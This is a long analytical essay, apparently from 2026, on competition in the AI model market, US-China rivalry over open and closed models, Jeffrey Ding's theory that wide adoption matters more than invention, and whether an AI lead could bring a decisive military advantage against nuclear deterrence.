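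Part of the AI market resembles the market for hit songs, because a short answer costs little to produce, but an agent that works for hours uses a lot of compute. A record company can always make more copies of a song, whereas an AI company that runs out of chips has to raise prices or turn customers away, which leaves business for the second-best company.

Long contracts turn some of this marginal cost back into a fixed cost. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about 11 years of revenue at its October run rate. Few companies can make commitments this large, so the need for compute limits how many can compete at the frontier, even if it does not favour the largest of them.

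### Network effects and user data

Network effects are weak in this market. A telephone becomes more useful when more people own one, but a programmer who uses Claude gains little when others use it too. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that network effects matter less for AI models than for social media. They worry more about a data feedback loop, in which a better model attracts more users, whose questions and corrections help the developer improve it further.

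*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 paper on competition in AI by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, described the same loop but said it was too early to tell whether it would favour the largest companies. So far, the loop has not been strong enough to protect a leader. OpenAI's ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026. The loop may still work within a speciality such as programming, where a company popular with programmers sees more examples of code that failed.

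Open-weight models weaken the loop, because a customer who runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data back to the developer. Chinese developers may get useful data at home instead. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, examines China's strategy of releasing open models. Telecomlive's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns* summarises its argument that Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots generate data that improves the models, which gives China a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage". Because that data comes from using AI in China, a large number of foreign downloads isn't evidence that the loop is working.

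### How readily users switch

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface and switch between them fairly easily. The study covered the daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025, around the release of three new ones. Each new model gained users quickly, and its use levelled off within a few weeks.

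Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from the previous Claude Sonnet, and the two Gemini models took few from any other model, which suggests that they attracted new demand. If buyers always moved to the best model, each release should have taken users from every competitor. Customers also stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens, against $3) and scored higher on one programming test (73 percent, against 60 percent for Claude without its reasoning mode).

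*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to December 2025 and added records of business customers from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of Azure customers that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 percent. But most of these customers still sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model. The researchers conclude that firms were mostly experimenting with the other models.

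Buyers did not even treat identical products as interchangeable. Many companies host the same open-weight models on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cut its price by 10 percent gained only about 12 percent more usage. If buyers cared only about price, nearly all would have moved to the cheapest host.

Many customers stay with their current provider even though they could easily leave, which helps that company whether or not it has the best model. Buyers also agree too little about which model is best for this to be a superstar market. On OpenRouter, no model led in every kind of work, and programmers, translators and lawyers often had different favourites.

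### Two forecasts of concentration

Azoulay and colleagues base their forecast on David Teece's 1986 theory of who profits from an invention. The answer depends partly on whether the inventor can stop others from copying it. It also depends on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to turn the invention into a product people will buy. If copying is easy but these assets are scarce, their owners collect the profits.

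They listed six such assets for AI: compute, the infrastructure to serve users, safety expertise, benchmarks, training data, and feedback from users. They doubted that patents and secrecy would keep capable newcomers out for long, but they expected large companies to use their control of these assets to keep the market highly concentrated. Startups would be confined to building applications on other companies' models, much as developers build apps for smartphones.

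They thought the best hope for competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away for its own reasons, and they had Meta in mind. After the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, other developers quickly built on them. By the end of that year, close to 30 percent of the language models introduced by startups and academic groups descended from Llama.

In October 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies whose models surpassed the original GPT-4, and competition had pushed prices close to marginal cost. They still thought the market could tip towards monopoly or oligopoly because of high fixed costs, data feedback, users' reluctance to switch and the possibility that a leader's AI would help it build the next model faster.

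The number of sellers has since grown, but most of the new ones develop open models. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies and groups with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Only 10 of the 85 made closed models, and no new closed-model developer had joined since April. So Azoulay and colleagues were right that few companies would sell closed frontier models.

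Azoulay and colleagues were also right that free models from a well-funded developer would preserve competition, but the main developers of these models turned out to be Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of open-weight models, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Free models also let startups avoid the role that Azoulay and colleagues predicted for them, since startups can now adapt a strong model and sell it as their own.

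### How often the leader changes

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's reached just over 40 percent by midyear, and xAI gained quickly from late August with a cheap model for programmers. Individual models rose and fell even faster. The ten most used models in December had about 60 percent of usage that month. The same ten had only about 30 percent in September, and none of them existed in February.

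OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly young technology companies, programming accounts for almost half of recent usage, and the data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Three of the study's four authors also work at Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.

Revenue covers more of the market and also shows a change of leader. The table gives run rates, which are recent sales scaled up to a full year. The first two rows come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the last comes from *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

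| 2026 | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Late July to August | 65 | 40 | 62 |
| End of October to November | 81 | 70 | 54 |

The figures in each row do not cover exactly the same dates, and some are estimates, so the small changes mean little. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the year with more than twice Anthropic's sales and had lost first place by the second quarter. OpenAI's recovery since then suggests that Anthropic's position is not secure either. Parekh gives the two companies' best models the same score, so their similar sales also fit a market in which equally good products have roughly equal sales.

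A market can be highly concentrated without having a permanent winner. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Demirer and colleagues found scores of 3,000 to 5,000 for many kinds of work on OpenRouter, and nearly 8,000 for translation. In a market with two sellers, a score of 8,000 means one of them has about 89 percent.

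A market split 60 to 40 between two companies scores 5,200 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, whether the same company always leads or the two swap places every year. The argument for withholding models depends on one company staying ahead long enough to collect lasting gains. High barriers to entry could keep a small group of companies ahead that long without determining which of them leads.

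Anthropic, the leader, is not making large profits yet. It had a small operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). Its run rate implies that the loss was roughly 3 percent of the quarter's sales. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026) adds that the company warned investors that its growth may slow sharply.

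Low profits now do not rule out high profits later. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets AI companies' constant price per token as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, they expect to earn more once they have customers. Whether they do will depend on the premium they can still charge as cheaper models improve.

### Falling prices and the premium for the best model

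The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. A 2026 version of their study, quoted in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the decline to developers needing fewer parameters for the same ability, hardware and software running models more efficiently, and competition forcing sellers to pass on the savings.

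Customers have mostly spent the savings on better models. The average price paid on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, while the median score of the models in use rose from 30 to 44 on an index of ability. Each additional point went with a price about 3.9 percent higher, so a model that scored 10 points higher cost about 48 percent more.

Many buyers still do not want the best model. In December 2025 the top model scored above 70 on the index, but 90 percent of usage went to models that scored about 60 or less. Demand for frontier models is stronger in some kinds of work than in others. The models programmers used had an average score of 51, compared with 32 for translators.

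A lead therefore loses its commercial value fast. A company can charge a premium for a new ability only until others offer it for much less, so it has to keep training new models to keep its premium. Leicht argues that if competitors can copy a model through distillation within six months, its developer has only six months to earn back its research spending.

Closed models still cost more than their benchmark scores explain. Open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same score, yet their share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers may distrust open models or want better customer support.

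Open models' share of spending must be far smaller than their share of usage. If they have 25 percent of usage and cost 13 percent as much as closed models, they account for about 4 percent of spending. Even with 45 percent of usage, they would account for less than 10 percent. This rough calculation assumes that customers use open and closed models of similar ability.

The leading companies take most of the revenue, even though followers are only months behind. Price competition among hosts of open-weight models probably explains more of this than the gap in ability does. Anyone may host such a model, so competition drives its price towards the cost of running it, whatever its quality.

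### American companies that use Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives have warned that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the chairmen's report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

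Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

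Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the broader download figures are hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository in the past year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* describes an earlier study that found China had 44 percent of downloads of popular new models and the United States had 28 percent. But a hobbyist who tries 20 models and deletes them adds more to these figures than a company that downloads one model and uses it a million times a day.

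Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that a startup that pitches with open-weight models has roughly an 80 percent chance of using Chinese ones, according to Memorandum. The estimate excludes startups that rely on closed models. The sales of Anthropic and OpenAI quintupled between January and November 2026, which is strong evidence that businesses still want closed models too.

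Open and closed models can both grow because they serve different needs. The Toulouse economists predict that customers who gain little from each use will choose cheap open models, while those who gain a lot will keep paying for the best. A closed developer might lose the customers in between, so it should cut prices for them. A company might use a cheap model to answer routine questions about holiday bookings and still pay for a frontier model to write its software.

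The chairmen compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) warns of a similar dependence. DoorDash's evidence suggests that such dependence is less likely. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought that replacing one of them could take six months, but it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

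Airbnb and DoorDash had also paid the Chinese developers nothing. A developer cannot easily take back a copy that a customer has downloaded, but it can put stricter terms on its next model. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Chinese developers therefore have some power over customers who want to keep upgrading, but much less than a supplier of hosted access has.

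The chairmen's better argument is that buyers may not know what they are using. A model can reach a company inside another firm's product, as Moonshot's did in Cursor, and the company can't replace a model it doesn't know is there. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

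Their first recommendation is that the United States build its own competitive open-weight models. This would help American companies avoid Chinese models, but Chinese companies could download the American ones too. So even politicians who are deeply suspicious of China see a commercial reason to publish good models instead of withholding them.

### Will companies ration the best models?

In the market described so far, anyone can buy the best model at the listed price. After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and OpenAI announced a similar programme, Leicht predicted that three pressures would make access to frontier AI selective.

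Developers will restrict access to their models partly for security. They will hold back models that could help attackers and check customers more strictly to prevent distillation. They are also short of compute, which forces them to choose whom to serve. Leicht accepts that the abilities of Mythos may be very cheap in a year, but he does not expect its successor to be cheap then. Cheap access to the previous model does little for a company whose competitors or attackers have the newest one.

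The third pressure is the US government. Leicht expects that once officials have a say in who gets a model, they will use that power for other purposes, such as trade negotiations, and perhaps to give American firms first claim on scarce capacity. He imagines new models going first to national security agencies, then to trusted American defenders, then to customers who have passed strict checks. Most others would get only limited products until the next generation arrived.

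Events since then partly support him. Access to the most sensitive abilities has become selective, though so far only for months at a time. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic still sells its least restricted models only to selected customers. But the ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept off general sale five months earlier.

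A developer that rations access to its model gives up sales, while the customers it does serve gain an advantage over competitors who cannot buy it. Those left out would have more reason to use the cheap open-weight models that already compete with the developer's. Leicht regards such rationing as harmful and suggests that allies offer cheap energy for American data centres in return for guaranteed access.

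### Company profits and national gains

The argument for withholding models is about countries, and a company's profits are only one part of what its country gains. Suppose a Canadian firm pays Anthropic $1 million and saves $5 million as a result. Canada gains $4 million. The United States gains at most $1 million, and less if Anthropic spends some of it on foreign equipment or has foreign shareholders.

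Airbnb's use of Qwen is a more extreme case because Alibaba paid to develop the model and received nothing from Airbnb. The direct benefit went to an American company and its customers. Alibaba may gain reputation or later cloud sales, but download figures do not measure either.

A government may value its companies' sales for other reasons, including taxes, jobs and the power to threaten to cut off foreign customers. That power is limited if customers can change models within weeks or months. Because prices fall so fast, a country that never has the best model can soon buy the same abilities for very little. Its gains therefore also depend on how widely its own firms use them.

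## Does a country gain more from inventing AI or from using it widely?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions, the country that gained most was the one that used the new technology most widely, whether or not it had invented it. If AI follows this pattern, a country whose models are a few months behind could still gain more than the leader by using AI more widely.

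### Two theories of technology and power

An older theory holds that a country grows faster than its rivals, and turns its wealth into power, when it nearly monopolises innovation in a leading sector. Leading sectors are the new and fast-growing industries of their day, such as textiles in the First Industrial Revolution and chemicals in the Second. Governments that accept this theory concentrate on attracting top scientists, funding research and preventing leaks. Withholding models from rivals fits the theory well.

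Ding proposed a different theory in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other technologies more useful. No country can monopolize innovation in a technology this broad, and most of the benefit comes when ordinary firms use it. Ding therefore looks at what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that enable large numbers of engineers to apply the technology.

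A modest improvement used across much of an economy can raise productivity more than a large breakthrough in one industry. If an industry makes up 4 percent of an economy and a breakthrough raises its productivity by 50 percent, the whole economy becomes about 2 percent more productive. A technology that raises productivity by only 10 percent, but in 60 percent of the economy, adds 6 percent.

### Machine tools and the rise of the United States

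In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry. According to the leading-sector theory, Germany should therefore have replaced Britain as the leading economy, but the United States did instead.

Ding credits machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to precise shapes. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing each piece to fit. The same methods worked for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars, so an engineer who learned them in one industry could use them in another. As these methods spread, American productivity surged. Even in chemicals, the United States benefited by applying basic processes across many industries.

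Japan is a useful test of the leading-sector theory, which predicted a change of leader that never came. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s, and prominent commentators expected Japan to overtake the United States. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that Japan's productivity grew as fast as America's in the industries that produced information technology, but far more slowly in the industries that used it.

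### Criticisms of Ding's theory

In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), five reviewers debate the book with Ding. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, so the theory explains the past but gives little guidance. Ding replies that patents offer early evidence, because researchers can count how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner's objection has less force for AI, because firms in industries from software to retail already use it.

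Drezner also points to the long delay before a general-purpose technology raises productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came only in the 1990s. If AI takes that long, the country that adopts it best will gain over decades, but few politicians plan that far ahead.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue that Ding does not specify beforehand which institutions spread a technology well, which makes it easy to credit whatever institutions the winner happened to have. Ding concedes that these institutions have changed form, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, but maintains that they serve the same function. Wei and Solingen also think Ding neglects obstacles from abroad, such as dependence on foreign platforms. An access restriction is another such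 obstacle.

David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the income per person. Ding answers that Japan came close anyway, with about 85 percent of American income per person and 71 percent of total American output in the early 1990s. But Ding also puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people with 85 percent of the income would produce only about 43 percent of the output. The 85 and 71 percent figures must use different price measures, and the gap probably arises because the yen was very strong at market exchange rates. Ding's reply therefore does not fully answer Kang's point.

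Ding said in a conversation with the think tank ECIPE (2025) that the theory does not fully account for Britain's rise. It tries to explain how technology led to that rise, assuming technology was the main cause. The theory also rests on a few cases of great powers, although for computers Ding tests it on a larger group of countries.

The theory favours the United States, which Ding thinks is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy because it has a deeper base of software engineers and its businesses take up new technology more readily. He criticises American chip controls as leading-sector thinking and wants the government to promote adoption at home instead.

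### Who uses AI most?

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI. The table's 2025 figures come from Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and its figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Country | Period | Share of working-age people who use generative AI (%) |
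|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025 | 26.3 |
| China | 2025 | 15.4 |
| Singapore | Second quarter of 2026 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | Second quarter of 2026 | 40.6 |
| United States | Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0 |
| Japan | Second quarter of 2026 | 24.7 |
| World | Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8 |

By this measure, the United States was ahead of China in using AI as well as in inventing it, so it currently has the advantage under both theories. But it ranks only 21st in the world for use. In the United Arab Emirates, which ranks first, 70.1 percent of working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Neither the Emirates nor Singapore built the leading models, so a country can use AI widely without inventing it, as long as it has access to what others build.

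The Chinese figure is probably too low. Microsoft bases its estimate on activity on Windows devices and adjusts for other devices, but many Chinese people use AI mainly on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also warns that Microsoft's data has limited coverage of parts of China. China has about 970 million people of working age, so 15.4 percent would be about 150 million users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had passed 100 million daily users by the spring of 2026, though use may have grown since Microsoft's estimate.

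Estimates for American firms vary even more. In the Census Bureau's survey, conducted every two weeks, the share of businesses that had used AI in any business function rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. That figure comes from Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending, and those customers may not be typical businesses.

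Much of the difference between estimates of AI use depends on what a survey counts. The Census Bureau counts each firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses the bureau's data, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work.

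Trends are also hard to follow because the Census Bureau's questions have changed. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". The broader question that followed raised reported AI use from about 10 to 18 percent. Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has required the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calls it an open question whether the new wording will affect the results.

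Ding's theory depends on widespread adoption, and American adoption is still uneven across industries and firm sizes. In May, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 24 percent of those with under 50.

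### China's "AI+" policy

The Chinese government has made wide adoption an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, which calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

A firm can meet these targets without becoming more productive, for example by installing an agent that nobody uses. Ding argues that central direction works well for high-speed rail but badly for general-purpose technologies, because small and medium-sized firms have to find their own uses for them. But a government can remove obstacles that no single firm can, such as a shortage of electricity or rules that keep hospitals from sharing data.

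### What has AI done for productivity?

Few firms have noticed an effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but about nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

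The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percent a year. Even if the true effect were ten times larger and only one country benefited, it would be far too small to produce the hundredfold income gap in RAND's model within 20 years.

In a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of respondents said AI had not changed their number of employees in the past six months (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The rest were split almost evenly between reporting increases and reporting decreases.

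These results describe a period before current models and agents existed, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They are consistent with Ding's theory, in which firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, but also with the possibility that AI's effect will stay small.

Even accurate adoption rates would be a poor guide to productivity, because they count all users equally. An OpenAI researcher who runs agents all day counts as much as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Adoption rates also leave out harm. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI quickly but handles its failures badly could gain less than a slower one.

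### An uneven contest between two powers

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, does not expect the United States or China to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he divides the competition into several fields: the best models, compute, the technology and standards that other countries adopt, and AI in physical systems such as robots and factories. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States stays ahead in advanced AI services while China sells slightly weaker, cheaper systems around the world and puts AI into machines.

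This describes the present well, but as a forecast it depends on the fields remaining fairly separate. If better models also made it much easier to design and control robots, the American lead in models could reduce China's lead in factories. Kahl's view is also compatible with export controls. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre recommend strict controls to protect the American lead, even though they warn that being first may not prove decisive.

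In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin goes further and argues that models are becoming a commodity, since Chinese ones come within a few percent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price. When good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them best, which Graylin thinks is China. Besides Doubao's users, he cites more than 180,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and China's 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots.

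The argument about cheap models is stronger than the one about robots. Cheap models make it easier to catch up through deployment, but they are cheap for everyone, and American firms such as Airbnb already run Qwen. Robots are weak evidence of AI adoption because many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements. They do show that China has factories and engineers ready to use better AI, which is closer to what Ding means by skill infrastructure.

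### Could capability matter more this time?

Adoption depends partly on capability, because people adopt AI when it becomes good enough to be useful. Microsoft attributes some of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that handle local languages better. The rise in American business use during 2026 also coincided with much more capable agents, though it could equally reflect lower prices or the time firms needed to learn.

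But this supports only a modest claim. A firm needs a model good enough for its work, and once several models meet that standard, the best one adds little to adoption. If a Korean office worker needs a model that is fluent in Korean, one that also solves research problems in mathematics is no more useful for that purpose.

A more serious objection is that AI could remove the obstacle on which Ding's theory depends, the need for skilled people to spread a technology. Electricity could not train electricians or redesign factories, so its spread depended on people who could. An AI that does an engineer's work could redesign a firm's processes, write the software and train the staff. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers. A country with such a system would depend less on skilled people to spread it and more on compute.

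AI that does research could also lengthen a short lead through the feedback loops that RAND describes. This objection is stronger than it was a year ago because OpenAI's research agents have improved rapidly. But a research system at one laboratory does not reorganise an economy by itself. Hospitals still need regulators' approval, factories need new machines, and customers have to trust the result. AI can speed up some of these steps, but it cannot do all of them alone.

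### What withholding a model would deny a rival

A country's gain from AI is roughly the share of its economy that uses AI, multiplied by the average productivity gain where it is used. The table uses invented numbers to show a case where adoption determines which country gains more. The rival uses AI more widely than the leader, but every additional six months it lags behind lowers its productivity gain by one percentage point wherever it uses AI.

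| | Share of economy using AI (%) | Productivity gain where used (%) | National gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Rival, six months behind | 35 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Rival, nine months behind | 35 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Rival, six months behind, with less adoption | 30 | 9 | 2.7 |

If withholding models puts the rival three more months behind, the rival loses less than 0.2 percent of its output and still gains more from AI than the leader does. It would lose more than twice as much if its AI adoption fell by 5 points.

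Now suppose that a new model can do whole jobs and raises productivity by 50 percent where firms use it. Once the rival had this model, its national gain would rise from 3.2 to 17.5 percent. If its firms could switch to the model immediately, each three-month delay would cost the rival about 3.6 percent of a year's output, an enormous sum for an economy of China's size. But the rival would lose that output only once, and would then catch up unless the leader had used the three months to build something that kept it ahead.

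## Would a lead in AI give a decisive military advantage?

A lead in AI could help a country win battles, but it probably would not let it dominate a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. That could change if AI enabled the leading country to build sensors, weapons and missile defences much faster than its rival could respond.

### From a better model to a decisive advantage

A country with a better model has to complete four steps to gain a decisive strategic advantage:

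1. It turns the model into a usable military capability.
2. It fields that capability on a large scale.
3. It achieves an effect that the rival cannot counter.
4. It is willing to use the capability before the rival catches up.

AI does best on well-defined problems with answers it can check, and many military problems don't have such answers. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. For example, nobody can rehearse disarming a nuclear power, so an AI could estimate the chance of success only from simulations, and its owners could hardly tell whether the estimate was accurate. The problem is smaller for tasks that armed forces can practise, such as identifying vehicles in satellite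 images.

Fielding a new weapon takes longer than designing it. An AI might produce a brilliant plan for a drone swarm, but the country would still need factories, parts, trained units and many small decisions about how to use it. Karl Mueller of RAND, who also contributed to the collection, expects armed forces to need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives.

A lead in models therefore carries over to the battlefield only if the leader fields new systems about as quickly as its rival:

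advantage in the field = lead in models + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

If the leader gets a model six months early and both countries need 36 months to turn it into a new fleet of drones, the leader has such a fleet to itself for six months. If the rival needs only 30 months, both fleets arrive at the same time. China might well build faster, given its strength in manufacturing. Software is different because a country can use a new model to analyze intelligence data or conduct cyber operations within weeks.

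Even a large and usable advantage may not bring victory. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. The US-led coalition did win the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive technological gap, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a monopoly that Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* puts at roughly four years. The lead of American AI models over Chinese ones is much shorter, at two to eight months.

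In August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, and Japan surrendered within days, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons achieved much less against the Soviet Union. It may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but it did not stop Moscow from helping communists take power across Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb.

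The United States had a usable weapon that the Soviet Union could not match, so it had completed the first step and arguably the third. But it had few bombs in the early years, and its leaders were unwilling to use them against the Soviets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they held back because they doubted the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

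In some ways, an AI lead looks weaker than the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons before 1949, whereas China can today. The bomb's effect was also clear after Hiroshima, while a government may be unsure what its own AI could achieve in a war.

Other differences favour the AI leader. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has trained one, while the early bombs took years to accumulate. The leader may also have a much better model by the time its rival matches the old one. The United States tried to regain its nuclear lead this way with the hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952, but the Soviet Union had one within three years.

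### Why nuclear weapons limit an AI lead

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating force. An enemy cannot safely invade such a country, even with a better army and a bigger economy.

Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such an auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

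North Korea shows how well nuclear weapons can protect a much poorer country. 80,000 Hours quotes Winter-Levy as saying that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. RAND's model sets the threshold for economic dominance at a hundredfold gap. Yet the two allies have failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, so a hundredfold lead in income would not by itself let the United States dictate terms to China.

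Nuclear weapons protect vital interests much better than marginal ones. A country is unlikely to risk its cities over a remote border district, so a lead in AI could decide a war over such a district. Fearon points out that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed territory whose Armenian defenders had no nuclear weapons.

Taiwan is a harder case, because both China and the United States care about it intensely. If China were first to use AI to find targets faster and more accurately, it might disable American forces in the region early in an attack. But Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders if both sides have it, since an attacking army has to cross open ground or water, where better sensors can detect it. So a lead in AI could be valuable without being decisive.

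### Could AI find the submarines and launchers?

Nuclear deterrence limits the military advantage of an AI lead only as long as the weapons can survive an attack and reach their targets. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined three threats to deterrence in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and again in their 80,000 Hours interview. A country could try to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

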